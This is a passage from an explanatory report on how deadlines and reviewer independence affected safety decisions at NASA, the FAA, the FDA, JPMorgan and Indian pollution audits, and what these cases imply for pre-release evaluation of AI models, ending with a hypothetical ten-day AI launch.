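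Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. He said the new rule might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. George Hardy, another NASA manager, was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch but said he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol therefore had a veto in practice. NASA's managers argued with the company until it changed its recommendation, rather than trying to launch without its approval.

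Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Engineer Roger Boisjoly testified that he and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the evidence again, with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they realised nobody was listening. Four executives then made the decision without them. Jerald Mason, the most senior, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching.

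Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his position. Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers couldn't prove it, and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have. Five of the boosters' six joints of this kind held, so even a perfect understanding of the danger wouldn't have proved that any particular seal would fail.

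NASA couldn't have proved that the launch was safe either. By the 3/n rule, 24 flights without a disaster show with 95% confidence only that the risk per flight is below about one in eight, and none of those flights had launched in such cold. When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses. When Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concern, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". OpenAI's expert testers were in much the same position when they thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

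Mulloy's manager, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to pass Thiokol's objection on to the people in charge of the launch. At about 11:30 p.m. he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, but they talked about ice and whether ships could recover the boosters in rough seas. Aldrich, the head of Kennedy Space Center, launch director Gene Thomas and NASA's top official for space flight, Jesse Moore, all testified that they hadn't known about the objection. Thomas said that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if they had known. He said this with hindsight, but the Rogers Commission also thought that a launch that day would then have been highly unlikely.

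The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".

### Vaughan's account of the same decision

The commission described managers who waived safety restrictions and kept bad news to themselves. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that the mistake had built up over years.

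O-ring damage first appeared on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol studied it and decided the joint had enough margin, and the shuttle kept flying. Each safe return made the next case of damage look more ordinary. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". On her account, nobody knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, because by 1986 the people who knew most about the joint had come to regard some damage as acceptable.

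The commission's evidence supports parts of both accounts. Mulloy had waived a restriction on the joint for six flights in a row without Aldrich or Moore finding out, which looks like concealment. But the booster project had stopped classifying O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no one wrote the reports that would have alerted Aldrich. Even Boisjoly's main chart that evening included the reasons Thiokol had been willing to keep flying.

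Vaughan explains the years before the launch better than the commission does. The commission is more convincing about the last night, because by then the engineers had stopped accepting the risk and their managers overruled them. A review can guard against managers who want to launch by giving the decision to someone else. That may not prevent gradual acceptance, because an independent reviewer who has sat through the same meetings may accept the damage too.

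AI evaluators could become used to warning signs in the same way. Some staff at OpenAI had seen several incidents end harmlessly before the Hugging Face breach, and people with that experience may let the next test continue.

### Columbia and the space station's deadline

In 2003 NASA was working to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, by February 19, 2004, as it had promised. The station had gone far over budget, and the White House and Congress were treating the date as a test of whether NASA could manage the station. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA managers received a screensaver that counted down to the deadline.

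The shuttle Columbia took off on a science mission on January 16, 2003. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing. Under NASA's design rules, nothing should hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Engineers made three requests for images of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue any of them. On February 1, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

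The board found that the engineers had again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. It also found that Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing Columbia's flight, had a conflict of interest because she was due to help manage the next shuttle launch. If she had treated the foam as a serious danger, NASA would probably have had to delay that launch and then the flights leading up to Node 2. This could have influenced her even if she wasn't reckless, because the problem was familiar, had never destroyed a shuttle, and was easy to regard as a maintenance issue.

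Most of the blame went to how NASA had divided authority. The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule and budget, as well as the waivers that let it fly without meeting a safety requirement. It had waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal. The safety staff meant to challenge the programme depended on it for funding.

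### NASA's technical authorities

The board wanted an independent technical authority to take over the waivers, so that the programme could still request one but no longer grant its own. The board's summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, gives this authority "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them". NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

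NASA eventually created three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for crew health. They are funded separately from the programmes they review and report through their own senior officials to NASA's administrator. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent, which goes up one level at a time and can reach the administrator. NASA says that for a crewed flight, officials present and reconcile these dissents at an agency-wide readiness review. Thiokol's engineers had no such route in 1986, when two middle managers could keep their objection from everyone above them.

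An authority like this still needs support from senior leaders. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fatal fire in 1967, set out four principles for such an authority in its report on 2025. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* lists them as independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards, enough resources and lasting commitment from leaders. The panel worried that staff losses and uncertain budgets were weakening NASA's oversight.

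### Bringing Starliner home empty

The technical authorities faced a public test in the summer of 2024. Boeing's Starliner capsule took off on June 5, carrying the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on a test flight that NASA expected to last one or two weeks. As it approached the space station, five thrusters failed and the crew briefly lost full control. They recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA then had to decide whether to bring the two astronauts home in the same capsule.

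Boeing was confident in Starliner, and NASA badly wanted it to work. NASA had hired two companies to carry astronauts so that one could fly if the other's vehicle was grounded, and only SpaceX was flying regularly. But after weeks of tests, engineers still couldn't predict how much the thrusters could do before they lost power again. On August 24 NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. Every group that NASA polled favoured this, including all three technical authorities, four field centres and the programme that managed Boeing's contract (SpacePolicyOnline, 2024).

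The decision was closer than the vote suggests. Ken Bowersox, who chaired the review, said that until the last week he had thought the crew might be able to return on Starliner. "With more time we might have gotten a lot smarter," SpaceNews quotes him as saying, but the capsule had to come home. NASA ran out of time with the evidence incomplete and took the safer option, whereas OpenAI's rules would let its leadership launch at that point.

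The safer option was easier to choose because its drawbacks were tolerable. Wilmore and Williams were safe on the station and could return with SpaceX, which they did in March 2025 after nine months in space. Two other astronauts lost their seats on the next SpaceX flight, and Boeing was embarrassed. In the earlier formula for the launch decision, C was small compared with the possible loss of two lives.

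At first, the Starliner episode looked like a clear success for the reforms. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) concluded that the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice" and that NASA had required proof that the return was safe, rather than requiring dissenters to prove it was unsafe. NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, had said during the debate that he was trying to combat "organizational silence", even if that meant moving more slowly. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) also quotes the programme's manager denying that there had been any yelling.

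### What NASA found out later about Starliner

NASA's own investigators gave a worse account in a report that the agency released in February 2026. They interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers. Some felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, and one described arguing against the majority as "pushing a rock uphill", according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Others did remember yelling.

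The advisory panel and the investigators may both have been right about what they saw. Panel members attended the formal reviews, where senior leaders asked for proof of safety. The investigators also heard from people who had been in the daily meetings, where managers and Boeing staff argued for the capsule. A formally independent reviewer can still find it exhausting to object every day for two months.

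The report is more critical of the June launch, which the same technical authorities had not prevented. Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, which carried no crew. NASA accepted the risk of more failures without establishing whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, wrote to staff that more than thirty launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that witnesses also described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

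Over the five years before the flight, the programme spent 41 months, about two-thirds of the time, within six months of a scheduled launch date. A team that always expects to launch soon has little chance to start a long investigation, even if each delay is short. AI companies that release a major model every few months are always in this position.

NASA waived a requirement for backup thrusters in the crew capsule, apparently without the data to justify it. Before the investigators reported, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had noticed that it couldn't tell how the decision had been made. When the capsule flew home without a crew, one of those thrusters failed. Officials said at the time that astronauts on board would have landed safely, but the later report, quoted in The Space Review, found that losing the one remaining backup "would have resulted in a loss of crew".

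NASA also let the programme investigate itself at first. It didn't declare a mishap, although the failures cost about 100 times the $2 million threshold for the most serious category. A declaration would have put NASA's safety office in charge. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports the panel's finding that, without one, it was unclear for too long who was responsible for the risk and who could make decisions. Isaacman declared the mishap in February 2026, 20 months after the launch.

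NASA's new administrator had an obvious reason to criticise the previous leadership and chose how to present the Starliner findings, but he didn't commission the investigation. It began in February 2025 and finished that November, before he took office, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026).

### How Boeing employees helped certify the 737 MAX

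An airline can't fly passengers on a new type of aircraft in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. American AI law has no such approval requirement. But the FAA has too few staff to check every part, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees check compliance on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid these authorised representatives and decided on their promotions, even though they were acting for the FAA.

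Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020 by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy as well as weak FAA oversight.

Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus was already selling a more efficient rival, the A320neo. The committee found that Boeing had put a countdown clock in a conference room used by the MAX programme. The company had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required simulator training for pilots. Staff who described MCAS as a major new system would have made that training more likely.

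The representatives didn't reliably correct for this pressure. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, whereas federal guidance assumed four. Business Jet Traveler reports that no rule required Boeing to tell the FAA, but that the committee called the omission "inexcusable". It adds that a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but didn't pass them on to the FAA.

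Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures don't show how often anyone approved something they shouldn't have, but fear this common is a serious problem for a regulator that depends on employees to speak up.

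Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) quotes the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Those experts were government employees, so moving all certification work to government staff wouldn't have been enough.

### The 2020 law and its first deadline

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each representative and assign them advisers from its own staff. Manufacturers can be fined for interfering with the representatives' work, and they have to disclose more information about systems like MCAS. The FAA can't delegate approval of certain critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

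Boeing still pays the representatives. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made the representatives more independent, but that the company could still retaliate through their salaries or layoff rankings. They had more formal protection than any evaluator at an AI company is known to have.

The law also contained a deadline that put pressure on the FAA. After December 27, 2022, the agency could not certify an airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults, and two new versions of the MAX lacked one. Boeing's chief executive said the company might cancel the larger version, the MAX 10. The FAA had not certified either plane by the deadline, and Congress exempted both from the rule in return for other safety improvements.

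This is good evidence that an approval requirement can survive a deadline, since the FAA kept working and the date moved. The memory of two recent crashes probably helped. Boeing could also take its complaint to Congress, which relaxed the rule at the last moment.

### Agreed limits, and what AI lacks

Engineers in these fields could often cite a specific number. Thiokol's engineers had 53°F, the FAA's guidance gave four seconds, and NASA had a rule about how many thrusters could fail before the crew was in danger. AI evaluators rarely have anything as definite, so a launch team can dispute the test as well as the result, and may be right to do so.

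A numerical limit helps only if the organisation has agreed to it beforehand. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, NASA had no launch rule for the temperature of the booster joints, and Mulloy used that as an argument for launching. NASA had a rule about Starliner's thrusters but waived it. With MCAS, the FAA never saw the result that contradicted its assumption. Challenger is the closest of the three to an AI launch, because the engineers were worried about untested conditions and had to defend a limit they had proposed that same day.

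Aircraft and rockets also change slowly. The shuttle flew for 30 years, so engineers could compare damage from one flight to the next, even if they drew the wrong conclusion. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and experience with the old one is only a rough guide to the new one. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off after launch, which NASA couldn't do once the boosters were burning. That makes some mistakes easier to correct, provided someone notices them in time and the model isn't open-weight.

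## Deadlines and paid reviewers in drug approval, banking and pollution audits

Reviewers in drug approval and pollution control make hundreds of similar decisions, so researchers have tried to measure how often a deadline or a reviewer's pay changes the result, which an investigation of a single accident can't show. Most of the drug studies found more safety problems in drugs that regulators had approved just before a deadline, though staff at the American regulator dispute the link. In an Indian experiment, pollution auditors filed far fewer false reports once factories no longer chose or paid them. Banking has no comparable measurements, but it has had an unusually exact standard for who may check a model, and a well-documented case in which a hurried check failed.

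### The American deadlines for drug reviews

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. For two decades before 1992, the agency had no time limit for its reviews, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies would pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA would aim to decide on 90% of applications by a target date. The target was six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a major improvement on existing treatments. For other drugs it was 12 months, shortened to ten after 1997.

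KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law required the FDA to meet its targets, but missing them put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk.

Unlike most evaluators inside AI companies, FDA reviewers don't earn more if the drug they review sells well. But they also have a deadline, and drug companies' fees pay for many of their jobs.

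The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines. The peak also moved when the standard deadline changed from 12 months to ten.

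### Drugs approved just before the deadline

It is harder to tell whether the rush made the reviews worse. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first test in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They looked at which drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

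The FDA found mistakes in the data Carpenter's team used. Carpenter admitted that the team had omitted four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency's own records were missing "a whole bunch". KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Severe safety problems affected 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the correction reduced the ratio from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

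These percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. At the 5% rate, about four of the 88 would have had problems, so the effect comes from roughly nine additional drugs in 13 years. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from 2 to 18 points. With so few cases, four or five missing warnings would change the estimate considerably.

The other difficulty is that the FDA doesn't choose at random which drugs to approve near a deadline. Reviewers may approve an easy drug early and argue about a difficult one until the last week. In that case, the difficult drug might have caused problems no matter when they approved it. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, denied in 2008 that the deadlines affected safety.

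Carpenter and three new co-authors tried to address this objection in the 2011 paper. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same disease and the company's experience with the FDA. Among 337 drugs, those approved near a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The paper also matched the drugs approved near a deadline with similar ones approved at other times. But neither method could adjust for a reviewer's unease about a drug, because the data didn't record it.

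In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed that paper, reported several clear errors in its data and added other factors that might explain the result. They then found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so his employer had an interest in this answer, while Carpenter was defending his earlier work. Serious safety problems are rare enough that a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

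Two papers from 2017 do not settle the dispute. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) covers 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, of which 32% later had a safety event. The rate was 1.9 times as high for drugs approved near a deadline (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Yet drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the others, so a quick review is not necessarily a bad one. The most likely explanation is that the FDA reviews easy drugs quickly, which supports the critics' point that a drug's difficulty influences when the FDA approves it.

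In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues looked for warning signs that reviewers could have used. Drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval, or had received priority review, were more likely to have serious problems later. Few other easily quantified factors predicted these problems. If reviewers couldn't have seen the problems in the data they had, more time with that data wouldn't have helped.

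Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines do the most damage to the last steps of a review. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that they had to rush to finalise labels and had too little time to consult outside advisers. A label tells doctors what dose to give and which patients shouldn't take the drug, so a rushed label can cause harm even if the FDA was right to approve the drug. Final checks of an AI model's safeguards also come late, so deadlines may affect them in the same way.

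Even if the deadlines caused harm, patients also got useful drugs sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines' net benefit may have been positive.

### Approvals before holidays

Reviewers also rush when nobody has set them a deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 18.64% of drug approvals across the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. None of these regulators is known to have a formal year-end quota, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals rose before Lunar New Year. Cohen and colleagues think the reviewers were trying to finish pending work before the holidays or the end of the year.

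Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. The American result held when the researchers controlled for the size of a drug's market, since drugs taken by more people get more reports. To test whether companies were timing risky applications to reach the FDA's reviewers in a busy month, the researchers worked out when each American application would have been due. Drugs due in December were no more harmful than others, so the companies' timing probably doesn't explain the result.

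Cohen and colleagues estimate that hurried reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. This range is much less reliable than the December pattern because it depends on the assumptions that haste caused all the extra reports and that the suspected drug caused each reported death. It also leaves out the patients the drugs helped. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that laxer review could do some good if regulators are generally too cautious, but this would not justify being laxer only in December.

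One proposal is to hold rushed drug approvals for a second review, for example in early January. An AI company that stopped announcing launch dates might still rush its approvals, since its staff would want to finish before a holiday or the end of a quarter.

### Who may check a bank's models

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose on their investments. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on checking these models. The guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who can find a model's faults and get them fixed.

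According to SR 11-7, effective challenge depends on competence, incentives and influence. Competence is the technical skill to understand the model. Reviewers have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they are separate from the people who build it and when the bank's pay and culture support criticism. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. In general, the people who validate a model should have no stake in whether it passes.

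Most AI evaluation teams would do better on competence than on incentives or influence, given their company shares and limited power over launches.

On April 17, 2026, the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A summary of the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists "effective independent challenge" among the things the agencies emphasise. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank for not complying. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

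The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI. For now, a bank following the guidance would have an independent person check its credit-scoring model, but the guidance doesn't include the same check for a chatbot.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan had independent validators in January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 was issued. That year the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. Traders in London made the bets for JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. In January 2013, a task force of JPMorgan managers published an account of what went wrong.

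The bank limited the office's "value at risk", an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in 20. In January 2012 the office went over its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own. Senior executives approved a temporary increase until January 31. The office could have reduced its bets, but it was also developing a new model that produced a lower figure for the same bets. Its staff pressed the Model Review Group, the bank's independent validators, to hurry. The group approved the model just before the temporary limit expired.

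The task force found some evidence that this pressure had led the Model Review Group to speed up its review and become more willing to overlook flaws. The model's developer had never built a value-at-risk model before and reported to the trading side. Staff ran the model by copying data by hand between spreadsheets, and the reviewers had noticed that this could cause errors. They had also done little to test the model against past results. They approved it on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but it never did.

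One of the spreadsheets mistakenly calculated changes in rates by dividing the difference between the old and new rates by their sum instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so every change came out half as large as it should have been. For example, the spreadsheet recorded a rise from 100 to 110 as 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force thought this had probably halved the volatility that the model measured. In May the bank went back to the old model, and its figure for the office's average value at risk in the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million.

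The traders chose the bets and the office had broken other limits too, so the new model didn't cause the losses by itself. But it let the traders stay under a limit without reducing their risk. An AI launch team could do the same by switching to an easier safety test after its model failed the original one.

The task force had reason to blame the investment office, whose leaders had already left, more than the bank's top management. Its criticism of the Model Review Group is more credible because that criticism reflected badly on the bank's central controls. By the standard of SR 11-7, the group was separate from the traders and had the authority to refuse, but it gave way to pressure over a deadline that another part of the bank needed to meet.

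### Paying pollution auditors from a common fund

The best evidence on who should pay a reviewer comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many factories there had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as AI developers often do with outside evaluators.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They chose about half of 473 factories at random for the new system, and the rest kept the old one. They assigned each factory in the new system an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians went back to a random sample of these factories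 to repeat the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from assigning more honest people to it.

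The factories' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The effect is moderate, but the state achieved it without stricter limits. The auditors' reports mattered because the regulator, unlike the auditors, could close a factory.

Because the researchers chose at random which factories entered the new system, they can be confident that the system as a whole caused the improvement. They can't tell how much came from assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally or repeating their measurements, because every factory in the new system got all three from the start. The fixed fee, which was high enough to cover careful work, may also have helped. The accuracy bonus began a year later, so comparing the two years gives a hint about its effect. But the bonus applied to every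 factory in the new system in the second year, so something else could explain any change.

A common fund for AI evaluators might therefore achieve little without repeat checks, which would be harder to do than in pollution audits. A second technician can measure the same chimney and show that the first reading was false, but two competent teams can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is, so their disagreement wouldn't prove that either had given in to pressure.

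### The three-lines model

Many large companies, especially banks, divide the work of controlling risk into three "lines". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains the model and adapts it to AI companies. The first two lines answer to management, and the third reports to the board of directors. JPMorgan's staff in 2012 fit the model fairly well.

| Line | Its job | At JPMorgan in 2012 | Schuett's equivalent at an AI company |
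|---|---|---|---|
| First | Run the business and manage its risks | The Chief Investment Office | Research and product managers |
| Second | Advise the first line and challenge it | Risk managers and the Model Review Group | Risk management, legal and compliance staff |
| Third | Check the other two and report to the board | Internal audit | Internal auditors who understand AI |

It isn't obvious which line an AI evaluation team belongs to. Schuett advises against giving second-line duties to technical safety and governance teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. An evaluation team inside the research department is probably closer to the first line, since it works for the people whose model it tests. NASA's technical authorities resemble a more independent second line.

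In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Among audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in 2021, the figure was 88%, and 96% at financial companies. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. There is some evidence that internal audit alone does. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. However, the survey measured only managers' perceptions, and an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing risk.

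Critics argue that extra layers create a false sense of security, because each group can assume that another is dealing with the problem. The second line may also not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. People in some industries complain that internal audit steps in too late. According to a US Senate inquiry, JPMorgan's auditors criticised the investment office's risk controls, but their report came on March 30, 2012, two months after the bank had approved the new model. By then, the head of the office had already told the traders to stop trading.

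Schuett still thinks the model is worth adopting. He argues that its effect depends largely on how a company carries it out, and that failures at banks may reflect poor execution. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test, because supporters can blame any failure on how the company carried it out.

### Internal audit at AI companies

A later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), focuses on the third line. Schuett argues that auditors could question how a company chooses its safety tests and challenge biased interpretations of the results. They could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its safety framework in substance or only formally.

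The auditors would give part-time directors a source of information other than the executives. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit reports on how reliable that assessment is. OpenAI's directors had no such source when they came to distrust Sam Altman in 2023, though Schuett does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome. He also suggests that employees could take safety concerns to the auditors, who can see confidential material and don't answer to the managers involved.

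The first of three main limits Schuett names is friction. He thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods OpenAI used to assess GPT-4's risks. Reporting serious flaws to the board might have delayed the release by weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, because rushed releases can be expensive. Alphabet's shares fell 9%, or about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. A launch team would be more likely to see the delay as a reason to keep auditors away.

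Senior managers can also capture internal audit through informal influence, even though it is formally independent, so Schuett wants outside auditors as well. The benefits also depend on individual auditors' ability and willingness to find problems, and few people understand both AI and auditing. He suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing.

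He adds that companies in a hurry to release a model might rush the audit, as JPMorgan's traders rushed the Model Review Group. An auditor who had checked the company's procedures months earlier would be less exposed to this pressure than one who began in launch week. But internal auditors normally advise the board rather than approve individual products, so they could stop a launch only by persuading the directors to act in time.

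When Schuett wrote the article, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit function. Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet had one, but he had found in 2022 that such teams often neglected AI's risks to society. No leading AI company is publicly known to have since set up an internal audit team that covers dangerous models and reports to its board. Anthropic's yearly outside review does part of an internal auditor's job, but the reviewers are not permanent staff who work for the directors. The EU's code of practice includes an assurance role, so some companies may have something similar that they haven't described publicly.

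## Which arrangements hold when the release date is fixed

Rules for stopping a release matter most in the last few days before a date that customers and investors expect. Real launches differ in so many ways that the effect of each rule is hard to isolate, so an invented launch is a clearer example.

### An invented ten-day launch

In a hypothetical case, a company announces that it will launch a model on day 10, counting only working days. Its evaluation team receives the final checkpoint on day 3. On day 8, in three of several hundred runs, the model gets past its safeguards and gives what looks like usable help with attacking a power grid. This could be a serious failure or a fault in the test, and the team needs six days, until day 14, to find out which.

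Under an advisory review, the team tells the chief executive that it suspects a failure but isn't sure. The chief executive can then launch on day 10 without rejecting any finding, because the team doesn't have one yet. If the failure is real, the company will find out after the public has been using the model for four days.

A reviewer with a veto can prevent this, but only by stopping the launch based on three odd runs. The launch team will ask how likely the failure is to be real, and an honest reviewer may have to put the probability below 50%. If the reviewer waits for better evidence, it will arrive after the launch, when it is too late to use the veto.

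If the launch needs the reviewer's approval, it moves to day 14 at the earliest because the test isn't finished. The launch team may lend engineers and computers to the testers, or ask the reviewer to sign on day 10 in exchange for a promise to investigate afterwards. JPMorgan's validators accepted a similar promise about the bank's risk model, and the bank never kept it.

A minimum test period changes the schedule before testers have found anything. Suppose the company adopts the EU code's guideline of 20 working days. The code, as published in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, doesn't say that the days start at the final checkpoint. If the company counts them from that point, it knows on day 3 that it can't launch before day 23, and it can warn its partners a week before the old date instead of the night before. The testers get their answer with nine days to spare.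 The company loses sales, and it also has to commit more staff time because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, longer outside evaluations need more oversight from its own employees.

A ten-day minimum would end on day 13, one day before the answer, and a company with no other rule could launch then. But a long minimum can discourage repairs. If engineers fix the failure and produce a new final checkpoint on day 17, a strict 20-day rule would restart the period and move the launch to day 37. The launch team might prefer to leave the failure unfixed, or call the fix too small to count. The EU code has a sensible compromise for models already on the market. A company that deliberately makes a material change must complete a full risk assessment before releasing it, but needn't repeat the parts that still apply.

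With a limited release, the company keeps its date but gives the model only to selected users. Suppose the model fails once in 1,000 requests and a full launch would bring ten million requests a day. Four days of full release would produce 40,000 failures, while four days at 1% of that traffic would produce 400. Vetted users are also less likely to attempt serious misuse, such as an attack on a power grid. But the company still needs a rule for who may widen the release, or the launch team will have the same argument again when it wants to add users. A limited release also offers little protection if one failure could be catastrophic, and none if the selected users can download the model and pass it on.

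| Arrangement | Day 10 | Day 14, if the failure is real |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory review | Launch, unless the chief executive chooses to wait | The public has had the faulty model for four days |
| Veto | Launch, unless the reviewer objects without proof | The same, if the reviewer stayed silent |
| Approval requirement | No launch, unless the reviewer gives in | Engineers can fix the model before release |
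| 20-day minimum | No launch, as everyone has known since day 3 | Engineers have nine days before the earliest launch date |
| Limited release | Selected users get the model | Few people have met the failure, and the company can withdraw access |

### The choices behind the rules

These arrangements combine several separate decisions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Choice | Option that protects testing | Best evidence | How strong it is |
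|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the date | Someone who knows how long the tests will take | Drug approvals bunched before deadlines | Strong that dates change decisions, disputed that they cause harm |
| Whether silence means release | No release without a signature | The aircraft regulator that let its 2022 deadline pass | Moderate, from a few cases |
| Who must prove what | The launch team must show that the model is safe | The Challenger and Columbia investigations | Moderate, because investigators study failures |
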